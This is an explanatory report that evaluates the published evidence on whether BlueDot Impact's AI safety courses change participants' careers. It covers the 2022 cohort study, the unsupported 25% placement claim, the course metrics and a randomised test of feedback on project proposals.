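# BlueDot Impact's evaluations of how its AI safety courses affect careers

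## The courses and what their evaluations try to measure

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, and on the related subjects of AI governance and biosecurity. It wants its students to work full-time on these problems and describes its mission as building "the workforce that protects humanity". More than 10,000 people have taken the courses, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, and alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. It is much harder to tell how many of them work there because of a course, and most of what BlueDot has published about its results provides only indirect evidence of this.

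### From a reading group to an organisation

The courses grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, England. In 2020 the group was the only regular AI safety activity in the city. Its members read a paper or blog post and met to discuss it. Newcomers lacked the background and did not come back, while the regulars kept explaining the same basics. Dewi Erwan was an organiser at EA Cambridge, the local group of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In November 2020 Erwan discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, who offered to write a structured curriculum.

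Ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world tried it out between January and March 2021, in two groups of five. Ngo then revised the curriculum, and in late May EA Cambridge opened applications to anyone. Erwan expected about 50 applications and received around 260. The team accepted 168 participants, found 28 facilitators, and started the programme over video calls in mid-July.

The next round began in January 2022, before BlueDot existed. BlueDot traced the careers of this round's participants two years later. Bernardi (2023), in *Jamie Bernardi*, told a Cambridge college's magazine that he, Erwan and Will Saunter founded BlueDot in August 2022 with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation, after demand for the courses had grown sharply. BlueDot's "About us" page describes the 2022 course as the first AI safety course, with 400 participants, but BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment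 course impact* (2024) describes it as the second iteration, with 342 offers of a place. The larger number may include a governance track that the team was preparing for the same months.

BlueDot trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. It began launching courses monthly in 2025 and moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco in 2026. It now has 20 staff. Most students start with a general course on AI strategy and then specialise in technical AI safety, governance or biosecurity.

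### What a participant does

The basic format has stayed the same since the first rounds. Participants read during the week, then discuss the reading in a small group with a facilitator. *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (Ngo, 2021) describes the early 2022 version. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) Organisers put participants into groups of four to six with similar prior knowledge of machine learning and safety, and each group met for an hour and a half a week. The first half of the course covered the reasons for worry, such as how an AI system might acquire goals its designers did not intend. The second half covered proposed technical solutions and ended with a week on governance. Participants then had several weeks for a project of their own, which they presented at a final session.

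By mid-2024 the course consisted of eight weeks of learning and a four-week project. BlueDot Impact's current introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, takes 25 hours over either five days or five weeks. Each day or week, students spend three hours reading and writing and join about eight peers for a two-hour call. The project is now a separate 30-hour course with weekly mentoring, which BlueDot Impact recommends taking after its technical course. Results from the 2022 cohort therefore come from a longer course than the one most newcomers take today, and one that included a project.

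### How a course might change a career

In early 2024 BlueDot Impact set out its theory of change, its account of how the courses lead to the outcome it wants. BlueDot first tries to find unusually motivated and able people. It keeps the courses part-time because it assumes such people already have demanding jobs. The course is then meant to motivate and equip them by having them weigh the arguments for taking a risk seriously, learn what others are doing about it, and meet people with the same interest. Finally, BlueDot connects them to openings.

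BlueDot Impact also helps participants find jobs by introducing them to employers. In its June 2024 appeal for donations, *Case for Support*, it said that it shared data on students with partner organisations, including Anthropic and the Centre for the Governance of AI, so that they could spot candidates. Its *Technical AI Safety* page now says that it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course", in which staff look for promising participants during the course and introduce them to hiring managers. BlueDot also pays some people to change careers. Its *Grants* page lists 84 career transition grants worth $5.3 million, which works out at about $63,000 each (BlueDot does not give the average). It also offers smaller grants for projects and, according to its *Programs* page, an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco with flights, housing and food covered. When a graduate has had a course, an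 introduction and a grant, it is difficult to say what the course alone contributed.

Every measure BlueDot has published tests some part of this route. Application numbers relate to the first step, and attendance, satisfaction and finished projects relate to the second. Job counts come closest to the outcome BlueDot cares about, but they combine the effects of all the steps. For example, BlueDot Impact's home page claims that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months.

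Job counts also reflect a selection effect, which is a difference in outcomes that comes from who joins a course rather than what the course does. BlueDot looks for people who are likely to do well. If it succeeds, many graduates will end up in good jobs even if they learned nothing. But finding these people can also affect their careers. If BlueDot spots an able engineer whom no employer in the field had heard of and makes an introduction that leads to a job, it has changed a career, whether or not the readings helped. A job count cannot distinguish that engineer from one who would have been hired anyway.

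### Three graduates

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the course. It can be very different from a count of graduates. In an invented example, three people finish a course, and each starts a full-time job in AI safety one year later. Without the course, Asha would have kept writing advertising software. Ben was already trying to enter the field and would have found a job after two years instead of one. Chloe had arranged her job before she enrolled.

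| Graduate | Start without the course | Years in the field, first five years, with the course | Years in the field without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Never | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Ben | After 2 years | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Chloe | After 1 year | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Counting the graduates who work in the field gives three successes out of three and twelve years of work. The course is responsible for five of those years, four of them Asha's and one Ben's. Ben's year is an example of acceleration, which means helping someone reach work sooner when they would have reached it anyway.

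The measured effect also depends on when people are counted. Eighteen months after the course, all three are in the field. Only Chloe would have been there without the course, so it has added two people. After five years it has added one, because Ben would have entered the field by then anyway. Counting late therefore misses the course's effect on people like Ben, who entered sooner because of it, while counting early doesn't distinguish them from people like Asha, whose direction it changed.

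Let Y₁ be the number of years a person works in the field after taking the course, and Y₀ the number of years the same person would have worked in it without the course. The effect of the course is the sum of Y₁ − Y₀ over everyone who took it. An evaluator can observe Y₁ but has to estimate Y₀, because these people did take the course. The estimate can come, for example, from similar people who did not take the course or from the graduates' own guesses.

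BlueDot's founders seem to have had both kinds of benefit in mind. Bernardi had spent four years getting to the front of the field and wanted to give others a faster way in, which is acceleration. In its launch announcement, BlueDot Impact described people who already had the interest and skills but wanted support to take "the career-switching leap". That group would include both Ashas and Bens, and the value of the courses depends a good deal on the proportion of each.

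### The first attempt: the summer 2021 programme

The EA Cambridge team first tried to assess its impact in late 2021, in a retrospective on the summer programme. The retrospective relied mainly on a feedback form, which 83 of the 168 participants (49%) had filled in by mid-November. About 120 people had attended at least three quarters of the discussions, so quite a few of these regular attendees did not reply.

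The question most relevant to careers was how likely participants thought they were to pursue one in AI safety. On average they put their likelihood at 57.5% before the programme and 68.0% after it, a rise of 10.5 percentage points. The organisers asked for both numbers on the same form after the programme, because people applying for a place have a motive to overstate their commitment. That concern is fair, but it meant that participants who had just spent nearly five hours a week on the subject had to recall what they thought months earlier, and they may well have remembered themselves as less committed than they were. Non-response could matter as much. If the 85 people who did not reply had not shifted at all, the average rise across the whole programme would have been about 5 points (calculated here from the published counts, not by the organisers).

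The starting figure is arguably more informative than the rise. The average respondent recalled that, before the first session, they were already more likely than not to enter the field. Many were presumably in Ben's or Chloe's position, and a later count of participants working in AI safety would have included them whether or not the programme had helped them.

In response to one question, participants "overwhelmingly" rated the programme as two to ten times more valuable than what they would otherwise have done with the time. This comparison covers only a few hours a week over one summer, so a participant could honestly answer "ten times" and still follow exactly the career they had planned. The organisers also warned that the people who replied might not represent the rest.

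Participants also rated the programme, giving averages of 8.5 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it, 7.8 for the discussions and 5.7 for the exercises. About 42% had become more concerned about the risks of AI, 49% had not changed their view, and 5% had become less concerned. Fifteen of the 28 facilitators also filled in a form. On average, they judged that 1.5 people in their group were at least 80% likely to pursue a career in AI safety, or roughly three in ten, since groups had about five people. This is a forecast by people who had reason to like their own students, and it does not separate out participants who had already decided before the course.

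The organisers believed that the programme was valuable mainly because it got people to read a well-chosen curriculum, helped them make contacts, and sped up their careers by showing them where the openings were. They also hoped that it had spread a basic understanding of AI risk among effective altruists and taught the team how to run such a programme at scale. They reported that participants had gone on to machine learning companies and scholarships, but did not say how many.

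The written comments fit the claim about speed fairly well. One participant already intended to leave a job around January 2022 and found that the weekly sessions made it easier to plan the exit. Another would probably have read most of the material eventually, but the course got them to it months or years sooner. A third became more certain that AI safety was the wrong career for them, at least for now. This would be a failure if success were measured by how many people enter the field, but Erwan thought it plausible that many participants could do more good on other problems, and wanted them to use the programme to find out.

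All of this evidence was about intentions. The programme had ended only months before, which left participants little time to retrain or change jobs, and the organisers had no comparison group of similar non-participants.

### Why funders need to know

BlueDot's courses are free to students, so donors pay for them and have to decide whether the same money would do more elsewhere. A commenter on Gergo's *Why not just send people to Bluedot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether a dollar given to local AI safety groups yields more good research-years than a dollar given to BlueDot. The answer depends heavily on which students count as having changed careers. If only Asha counts, each changed career costs three times as much as it does if Ben and Chloe count too. In its 2024 appeal, BlueDot expected its cost per student to fall from £1,200 to £550. That figure is useful for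 budgeting but doesn't give the cost per changed career, for which the appeal relied on the 2022 cohort study.

BlueDot's main known backer is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that GiveWell notes has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy originally announced its 2024 grant as £3,867,018, about $5 million, over two years. The foundation Good Ventures lists the August 2024 grant at $2,468,511 in *BlueDot Impact* (2024), which notes that the amount changed in February 2025 but gives no reason. Good Ventures also confirms that Open Philanthropy later recommended $25,649,888 over three years for general support, and Good Ventures' *Grants Database* dates that award to June 2025. The database lists $954,911 in the same month for ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps. BlueDot says it has raised $71 million from all sources.

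### Published evaluations

The dates for 2024 come from BlueDot Impact's *Blog* and from the posts themselves.

- Late 2021: the EA Cambridge team's retrospective on the summer 2021 programme
- 19 March 2024: *2023 Impact Report Summary*, by Dewi Erwan
- 20 May 2024: *2022 AI alignment course impact*, the study of the 2022 cohort, by Erwan
- 2 July 2024: a retrospective on the March 2024 alignment course, by Adam Jones of BlueDot
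- 13 September 2024: *Summary of AI alignment participant user interviews*, by Jones
- 21 October 2024: *Does project proposal feedback result in better final projects?*, by Jones
- 30 October 2024: *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, by Jones
- On the website in November 2026: the six-month placement figure

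## The study of the 2022 cohort

BlueDot has published a person-by-person follow-up of only one cohort. In May 2024 Dewi Erwan, who had run the 2022 alignment course with Jamie Bernardi, reported that 18 of the 342 people offered places were working on AI safety at the time of the offer, and that 123 were working on it roughly full-time two years later. Erwan argued that about 20 of these 123 would not be in the field without the course, and that it had helped another 85 find good roles sooner.

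BlueDot compared the same people before and after the course, with no comparison group of people who had not taken it. It did not, for instance, look up the 108 applicants who got no offer. This is normal for the field. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked 17 programmes, including BlueDot, and found no published comparison group at any of them. Without a comparison group, the study cannot separate the effect of the course from other things that happened to these people between early 2022 and early 2024, such as the release of ChatGPT. It can give an idea of how many of them ended up in AI safety, though that number depends on several judgements that BlueDot does not fully explain.

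### Counting who worked on AI safety

BlueDot Impact took its starting figure from application forms. Applicants had until 15 December 2021 to send in a CV or LinkedIn profile and describe their experience in AI safety and their career plans. BlueDot Impact assessed this material for each of the 342 people and estimated that 18 were already working on AI safety.

For the later figure, BlueDot staff searched online for each person, checking LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for "signs of AI safety-motivated work". In January 2024 they also sent alumni a survey about what they had done since the course. The table gives the resulting counts, with percentages recalculated here from the published numbers.

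| Group | People | Share of 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 342 | 100% |
| Working on AI safety when accepted | 18 | 5.3% |
| Working on it roughly full-time in early 2024 | 123 | 36.0% |
| Rise | 105 | 30.7% |
| Part of the rise: no stated interest in such a career beforehand | 20 | 5.8% |
| Part of the rise: already hoped for such a career | 85 | 24.9% |

Erwan gives the share in early 2024 as 37%, which is slightly too high. The share would round to 37% only if BlueDot had found at least 125 people in the field or had divided by 336 or less. The error makes no practical difference, but it appears in every version of the post.

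Subtracting 18 from 123 gives the number of new entrants only if all 18 of the original workers were still in the field two years later. If three of them had left, 108 people would have entered. Erwan then sorts the 105 by what they wrote in their applications, as if they were identified people, so presumably either nobody left or BlueDot did not account for departures.

The two counts also used different standards. The first covers people "working on AI safety" and the second covers people working on it roughly full-time. If BlueDot included part-timers among the 18, the number working full-time rose by more than 105. But BlueDot based the first count on one application per person and the second on a survey and everything it could find online, and a wider search usually finds more people. Anyone already working on AI safety in 2022 whose application didn't show it would appear as a new entrant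 if BlueDot found them in 2024.

Readers could more easily judge how serious this is if BlueDot had defined AI safety work. A doctoral student studying the inner workings of neural networks, a civil servant drafting AI policy, the organiser of a university reading group and an engineer training language models at Anthropic could all describe their work as motivated by safety. Readers cannot tell which of them BlueDot would have counted.

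A 2024 alumni survey by MATS, another programme, in which newcomers do research under experienced mentors, gives some sense of how much a definition can matter. It found that 78% of those who replied were working on AI alignment, with 49% working or interning in the field and 29% doing independent research. A reader who would count only jobs and internships can use the 49%. BlueDot doesn't break down its 123 in this way, so that figure could include many people living on savings or short grants, or hardly any.

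Erwan also does not say who did the classifying. The post uses "we" throughout, which suggests that the people who ran the course, or their colleagues, decided who counted as a success. They would have known which answer made the course look better in every borderline case. Erwan does not mention the common safeguard of having two people classify each case separately against a written definition, then reporting how often they agreed.

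BlueDot will also have left out some people it should have counted. Someone who works on AI safety for a government may keep a sparse LinkedIn profile, and if they also ignored the survey, BlueDot probably placed them among the 219 people it did not count. The figure of 123 could therefore be too low or too high. It seems reasonable to treat it as a rough estimate by people who knew the field well and wanted the course to succeed.

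### Offers and graduates

BlueDot's headline figure is a percentage of everyone who received an offer. In the conclusion, however, Erwan calls the 123 "graduates" of the course, though BlueDot does not know how many of them finished it.

Erwan explains that in 2022 the team had "no idea if people were doing the readings or who attended each session". Facilitators could report attendance on a form after each session, but usually did not. BlueDot Impact confirms in its summary of 2023 that it was still not tracking attendance at the start of that year.

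The summer 2021 programme offers a rough guide to what this could mean. About 71% of its participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions. At the same rate, about 244 of the 342 people in the 2022 cohort would have been regular attenders. If all 123 people in the field came from that group, then half of the regular attenders went on to work in AI safety, which is a better result than the published one. But if the regular attenders were no more likely than the rest to enter the field, about 35 of the 123 missed a good part of the course, and it is hard to see why the course should get much credit for them. (These are calculations made here. BlueDot has published neither figure.)

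An organisation that counts only the people who finish can raise its success rate by losing its least committed students along the way. BlueDot avoided this by counting from offers. However, its count of 123 includes anyone who accepted a place, never turned up and later found a job in the field. BlueDot could use the attendance data it began collecting in 2023 to check for this in later cohorts.

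### The 20 and the 85

To estimate how many of the 105 owed their careers to the course, Erwan looked at their applications. Twenty had expressed no interest in a career in AI safety and either intended to do something else or had not planned a career. The other 85 wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so, but were not yet contributing. In the invented example of the three graduates, the 20 would be in Asha's position and most of the 85 in Ben's, though some could be in Chloe's.

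This is probably the most useful step in the study. Without it, readers could have credited the course with all 105. BlueDot also had a record of what people planned before the course, which is much better than the memories the organisers relied on in 2021.

Even so, a plan on an application form is weak evidence of what someone would have done. The 20 were interested enough in AI safety to apply for eight weeks of reading and discussion about it, and some of them might have gone into the field anyway, especially those who had no other career in mind. Conversely, some of the 85 may have been much less decided than they appeared, since applicants have a motive to sound committed, as the organisers had recognised in 2021. In that case, the course could have changed the direction of more than 20 people.

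Erwan's two descriptions also leave out applicants who liked the idea of working in AI safety but had no plan for doing so. BlueDot must have put such people in one group or the other. Moving five people from the group of 85 to the group of 20 would raise the number of changed careers by a quarter.

Besides using the applications, BlueDot compared the 20 people's plans from January 2022 with what they had done since, read their survey answers, and concluded that "most of the 20" would not be working in AI safety without the course. The post's conclusion drops "most" and gives the estimate as 20, though "most of the 20" could mean anywhere from 11 to 19 people. Erwan gives no reason for the change, and the more cautious wording seems safer.

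How well the survey supports either version depends on its response rate (the share of people sent the survey who answered it), which BlueDot has not published. Thomas-Walters found that only two of the 17 programmes had published theirs. MATS reported a rate of 46%, or 72 people. If the people whom BlueDot found in the field had replied at that rate, BlueDot would have heard from about 9 of the 20 and 39 of the 85, and would have known about the rest only from an old application and whatever they had put online. People who felt that the course had helped them were presumably also more willing to respond.

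BlueDot has not published the questions either, and their wording matters. Almost anyone who enjoyed the course is likely to give a favourable answer to "How did the course help your career?" A donor would learn much more from "What would you be doing now if we had turned you down?", though that is harder to answer.

Based on the survey, Erwan claims that the course helped the 85 find suitable roles sooner and gave them tools to do more good in those roles. Both claims are plausible, and the first matches what some participants wrote in 2021. But the conclusion extends the benefit to all 85, and Erwan does not report how many of them described it or estimate how much sooner they started. People count as accelerated whether they found a job one month earlier or eighteen months earlier, and in either case they would have been working in the field by early 2024 even without the course.

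### Cost per career

Erwan puts the cost of the course at roughly £440 per student. At that rate, 342 places cost about £150,000. BlueDot's post does not give a cost per outcome, so the following figures are this report's own calculations from the post's numbers.

The course cost about £1,400 per new entrant if it is credited with all 105, and about £7,500 if it is credited with only the 20. If "most of the 20" means 11, the cost rises to nearly £13,700 each. The highest figure is almost ten times the lowest, solely because they credit the course with different numbers of entrants from the same group.

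It is unclear what the £440 includes. *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the call for facilitators for this round, offered them £800 each. With five participants to a group, that comes to £160 per student, or a little over a third of the total. Erwan reports that two people spent two weeks assessing applications and one person spent three months on logistics, about four months of work in all. The remaining £280 per student would pay about £24,000 for each of those months, so the £440 presumably also covers other things, such as overheads or work on the curriculum. It would not include money that others later spent on the same people through grants or further training, which some of them probably needed before they could get a job.

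Neither £1,400 nor £7,500 is a very good measure, because the first is calculated as if every accelerated career were a changed one, and the second as if acceleration had no value. A better measure would be the extra years people spend in the field because of the course. The table below assumes, for illustration, that the course added three years of work for each of the 20, and shows how the result changes with the average time gained by the 85.

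| Average time gained by each of the 85 | Years added by the 85 | Years added by the 20 | Cost per added year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | £2,500 |
| 1 month | 7 | 60 | £2,200 |
| 6 months | 43 | 60 | £1,500 |
| 1 year | 85 | 60 | £1,000 |

If the 85 gained a month each, they account for little of the benefit, and the case for the course depends almost entirely on the 20. If they gained a year each, they account for more than half of the benefit. BlueDot could have asked its alumni in January 2024 how much time they gained, and the answer is probably the missing detail that would most change a donor's view.

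Many donors would still consider every figure in the table low, since a researcher's annual salary is far more than £2,500. Even if only five of the 20 had entered the field because of the course, and the 85 had gained nothing, an added year would have cost about £10,000. But the calculation assumes that the course changed at least some careers, and a before-and-after comparison cannot establish how many.

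Erwan expected later courses to achieve more than this one. By 2024 BlueDot was tracking attendance and reading, breaking up poorly attended groups, and using trained facilitators who each led five to ten groups. The field also had more jobs. These changes to the course are good reasons to think that the teaching had improved, but they do not show that a later student was as likely as a member of the 2022 cohort to change careers because of the course. The growing job market would also have made it easier to enter the field without the course.

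### The dispute over the title

On 21 June 2024, the study appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Readers objected to its original title there, which described the percentages as the share of people "having an impact".

One commenter found the title confused, arguing that there was no way that 5% of people had had no impact and 37% now had a substantial one. To this commenter, BlueDot seemed to have measured how many people identified themselves as working on AI safety. The commenter also thought it misguided to equate such work with impact, because there are many other ways to have an impact. They liked the course overall, but thought that the post read like marketing, provided little evidence and was therefore hard to trust. A second commenter had taken the two percentages for results from two successive years of the course, and suggested leaving numbers out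 of the title.

Erwan thanked them and changed "having an impact" to "working on AI safety", so the post is now called *2022 AI Alignment Course: 5→37% working on AI safety* (2024). The new title is clearly better because it names something BlueDot tried to count. The first commenter's wording was not quite right either, because BlueDot's staff judged what people were doing from their online profiles as well as from their own reports.

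The objection about impact also applied to the text, which did not change in response. Erwan still writes that the course "accelerated the impact" of the 85, but the evidence is about the jobs they found and how they felt about the course. A job in AI safety may do a great deal of good, very little, or some harm, and BlueDot did not try to find out which. The version on BlueDot's blog still has "impact" in its title.

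The new title also kept the arrow between the two percentages, which makes it easy to credit the course with the whole rise. An example of this reading is the automatically generated summary that the Effective Altruism Forum's team posted under the forum's copy of *2022 AI Alignment Course*. According to the summary, the course "significantly increased" the number of participants working on AI safety, "demonstrating its effectiveness".

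## Later placement figures and measures of the courses themselves

On its home page in November 2026, BlueDot Impact claimed that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". This is the only placement rate it advertises for its recent courses. BlueDot does not define an impactful role, say which group of people the percentage is based on, date the figure or explain its method. Thomas-Walters criticised the same omissions in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*.

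The 25% figure is at least eight months old. It appears in a copy of BlueDot's home page that Longterm Wiki stored on 20 March 2026, when BlueDot counted more than 6,000 alumni. By mid-November it counted more than 10,000. The rate may have held steady while the total grew by two-thirds, or BlueDot may not have recalculated it. Judging by their titles, the posts listed in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) and on its blog up to November include interviews with people who changed careers, but no report on what graduates as a group went on to do.

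### A quarter of whom?

On its page for the technical course, BlueDot Impact says that it has trained more than 10,000 people, "with 100s now working on making AI go well". If the 25% applied to all alumni, about 2,500 people would have found impactful roles. That is about the size of the whole field, and BlueDot's graduates cannot plausibly fill nearly all of its jobs. In an earlier post about recruiting founders, BlueDot Impact estimated that around 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety, and the figure given in its October 2026 podcast with Erwan was two to three thousand.

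Some of the 10,000 finished too recently to have had six months to find a job, but leaving them out does not solve the problem. A quarter of the 6,000 alumni BlueDot had in March would still be 1,500 people. If "100s" means fewer than 1,000, and most people who found roles are still in them, the 25% must refer to fewer than 4,000 graduates. The table applies the rate to several possible groups. (These are calculations made here, and BlueDot has not said that it used any of these groups.)

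| Possible denominator | People | A quarter of them | Fits "100s"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alumni, November 2026 | 10,000 | 2,500 | No |
| All alumni, March 2026 | 6,000 | 1,500 | No |
| Half of all alumni, if only half finished | 5,000 | 1,250 | No |
| Everyone trained in 2024 | 3,500 | 875 | Yes |
| One round of 400 people | 400 | 100 | Yes |

The simplest explanation is that BlueDot measured one or a few recent cohorts. If so, selection probably explains much of the rate. In posts from April 2026, BlueDot Impact said that it rejected more than half of applications to its introductory course and about 75% of applicants to its governance course. It sought people "already taking action", for instance by applying for roles, and advised applicants to ask themselves whether they would act on the course fully within six months. Selecting this way makes sense if BlueDot wants to spend its time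 on people likely to enter the field, but a quarter of such people might well have found a relevant job within six months without the course.

BlueDot may also have counted only students who finished. The word "graduates" suggests this, but BlueDot has used it loosely before. In its summary of 2023, BlueDot reported over 2,000 graduates since 2022, although it had no reliable attendance records for the earlier students. As the table shows, counting only finishers would not be enough by itself unless well under half of all students finished.

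Another possibility is that the 10,000 includes people who took only the free introductory course, which is self-paced and takes 90 minutes, and so are not graduates of a full course. This seems less likely, however, because BlueDot Impact says on its "About us" page that over 10,000 people have taken its "cohort-based courses", in which students meet in groups.

The figure could also come from a survey. Suppose BlueDot wrote to 1,000 graduates, 300 replied, and 75 of those said they had found an impactful role. BlueDot could report a rate of 25%, though only 7.5% of the graduates it contacted had reported finding such a role. Graduates who found such roles are presumably more likely to reply, so the true rate could be well below 25%.

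It is also not entirely clear whether BlueDot counts people or completed courses. If someone finished two courses in the spring and found a job in the summer, BlueDot might have counted that job twice, because it came within six months of each course.

BlueDot's totals are hard to reconcile. Its yearly figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to 1,300, yet it reported over 2,000 graduates in March 2024. Other rounds in 2022 or courses in early 2024 might account for the difference. BlueDot gives a total of over 5,000 on one undated page and over 7,000 on another, its profile on the jobs site Impactpool, presumably because it wrote them at different times. The Impactpool profile adds that "hundreds" of graduates now work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute alone. If that is accurate, the total across all employers should be noticeably higher, and "100s" may be an understatement,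 though it would have to be a very large one to be consistent with 2,500.

### What counts as an impactful role

Even with a clear denominator, the rate would depend on which jobs BlueDot considers impactful, and people who work on AI safety disagree about this. One outside critic complained that BlueDot's alignment course seemed designed to send people to AI companies' alignment teams and similar experimental work. The critic noted that BlueDot had dropped its module on agent foundations, theoretical research on how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions. Three-fifths of the articles in one short version of the course were about training AI models on human or AI feedback, a standard industry method. The critic acknowledged that most people in the field would recommend the same route and that there was no well-known alternative.

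Jones reports a related concern from a facilitator on the June 2024 course, who thought the techniques BlueDot taught did not help people understand how to address the fundamental problems of alignment. Someone who shares this view might see little value in a graduate joining an AI company to work on those techniques, while BlueDot would probably count that as a clear success. The organization lists the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first among the places its technical course can lead, followed by fellowships, technical policy and starting something new.

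Even without settling this disagreement, BlueDot could usefully report how many graduates went to AI companies, governments, nonprofits and fellowships. Readers could then apply their own view of what helps. The logos of alumni employers on its website, which in March 2026 included Apple and Amnesty International, are a poor substitute because they don't show what graduates do there or when they joined. Some alumni were already in their jobs when they enrolled. In its 2024 appeal, BlueDot said it had trained technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

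### The 2023 report and the 2024 appeal

BlueDot's two earlier accounts of its impact contain little to support a placement rate. The summary of 2023 counts people and groups that used the courses, but not people who changed jobs. Besides the 2,000 graduates, BlueDot reported a pilot biosecurity course with 100 professionals and estimated that over 100 local groups around the world were running their own courses from its curricula. These numbers are good evidence of demand, and the local courses suggest that the curricula were useful to people BlueDot did not teach directly.

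BlueDot relied on three anonymous testimonials for the effect on students. One student said they could now hold their own in conversations with experts on AI governance. Another met someone through the course's Slack channel, worked on a project with them, and planned to work with them again. A third had one-on-one conversations with other participants and later met some of them at conferences. None of the three students mentioned a new job. BlueDot chose the quotations to illustrate the courses' value, so they don't show what a typical student experienced, but they give some idea of how a course might help. Two of the three are about meeting people, which fits BlueDot's belief that connections matter as much as reading.

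In its 2024 appeal, BlueDot said that alumni had gone on to develop Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policies (the company's rules for matching safety measures to the abilities of its models), test AI systems at the UK's AI Safety Institute, and study the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind. It gave no names or numbers and did not describe what the course had contributed to these roles.

Such examples deserve some weight because a few people may account for most of the good a course does. A donor might reasonably care more about one person who shaped an AI company's safety policy than about fifty who took junior jobs, and a percentage would not show that difference. But the more the case depends on a few people, the more it matters whether they would have done the same work anyway. A short history of each person's career, with their own account of what the course changed, would have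 been far more persuasive than a list of roles.

The appeal's only career count came from the 2022 cohort, and BlueDot described the 123 people it had found in the field as working in "impactful AI safety roles". It also told donors that its courses were by then "far more effective". BlueDot offered no later career data to support that second claim, but it did have data on how the courses were going.

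### Attendance and projects

Jones's review of the alignment course that ran from June to October 2024 is the best source on measures of the courses themselves. BlueDot wanted more capable people doing useful work, but Jones acknowledged that it could not easily tell whether graduates were having a positive effect or how much the course had contributed. Many graduates would also need further training before they could do much. Jones therefore used proxies such as attendance and finished projects, and assumed that improving them was good if nothing else got worse. He mentioned an internal effort, "operation priority paths", to measure BlueDot's goals more directly, but left the details for another article.

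| Measure | February 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted projects that judges rated high-quality | Not given | 42% | 56% |
| Participants who submitted a high-quality project | Not given | 15% | 28% |
| Participants who attended session 8 | Not given | 71% | 67% |

BlueDot had made changes that could explain the large rise in submissions. It kept participants in the same group for the project phase, gave them templates for the proposal and the write-up, and had them set weekly goals. It had also changed its advertising, so the June participants may have differed from the March ones, but the changes to the project phase seem likely to account for at least part of the rise.

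The rise in quality is harder to interpret because BlueDot also changed how it found judges. In June it recruited them through a public advert and a short work test, whereas it had previously relied on staff, facilitators and personal contacts. More generous judges would have increased the share of projects rated high-quality even if the projects were no better. BlueDot could have checked this by asking the new judges to score some of the March projects without telling them which round they came from.

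Jones suggested that attendance fell because BlueDot had added a week to the course. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because participants in both rounds had already met seven times before session 8. The March course had seven learning sessions and the June course had eight, and BlueDot's session list shows that the eighth session in March was the first of the project phase. However, the two sessions had different purposes, and a fall of four percentage points may be too small to mean much.

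These figures are useful for judging whether BlueDot was getting better at running a course, but they are much weaker evidence about careers. A finished project gives a newcomer something to show an employer, and BlueDot now presents its project course as a way to build a first portfolio piece. But BlueDot has not published how many people who finished projects later found jobs, or compared them with people who dropped out. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because people who complete an independent project in their spare time are probably more determined to enter the field than those who drop out.

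Jones's impressions may be more relevant to careers than the percentages. He judged that participants picked up knowledge of the field very well, but that the course was only "okay, but not excellent" at building motivation and skills. By skills he meant critical thinking, clear writing and the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones. Many hiring managers had told BlueDot that people trying to enter AI safety lacked these skills. He thought most participants had gone from "poor" to "okay" at judging research ideas. If he was right, the course was strongest at teaching knowledge that people could also get from its free reading list, and weaker at teaching the skills that employers found scarce.

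### A randomised test of feedback

During the same course, BlueDot Impact tested whether written feedback on project proposals led to better projects. Staff had time to review only about half of the proposals, so they chose which ones at random, using each proposal's randomly generated database ID. They commented on 41, suggesting ways to narrow each project and make it more novel or useful, and left 40 without comments. They excluded one other proposal because its author had asked for feedback before staff assigned it to a group. Everyone still received feedback from their facilitator and the other participants.

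Judges later scored the finished projects from 1 to 5 on communication, relevance and research quality. Research quality counted double, so the maximum total was 20.

| Result | With staff feedback (41) | Without (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a project | 78% | 85% |
| High-quality | 49% | 60% |
| Communication | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Relevance | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Research quality | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Total score | 12.5 | 12.7 |

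None of the differences was statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced them. BlueDot had expected at least a small benefit, and concluded that it should either stop giving this feedback or change it substantially. It suggested that participants might already get enough feedback from others, that beginners' projects depend more on time and skills than on the idea, or that early criticism might have discouraged people. It had not tested any of these explanations.

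This design is much better than a before-and-after comparison because participants were chosen at random to receive comments, so the two groups should have been similar in ability and motivation. BlueDot also deserves credit for publishing a disappointing result in full. But the test covered only one addition to a course that everyone was already taking, and BlueDot measured projects rather than jobs, so the test cannot show whether the course as a whole changed anyone's career.

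The test was also too small to rule out a useful benefit from feedback. By this report's rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a 10-percentage-point rise in the submission rate to a 24-point fall. For the share of high-quality projects, the range is from a 10-point rise to a 33-point fall. (The second range treats the 49% and 60% as shares of all proposals. BlueDot describes them as shares of submitted projects, but the first group must have submitted 32 projects, and no whole number out of 32 rounds to 49%, while 20 out of 41 proposals does.) To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, BlueDot would have needed about 350 proposals in each group, almost nine times as many as it had.

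## Outside criticism and the missing comparison group

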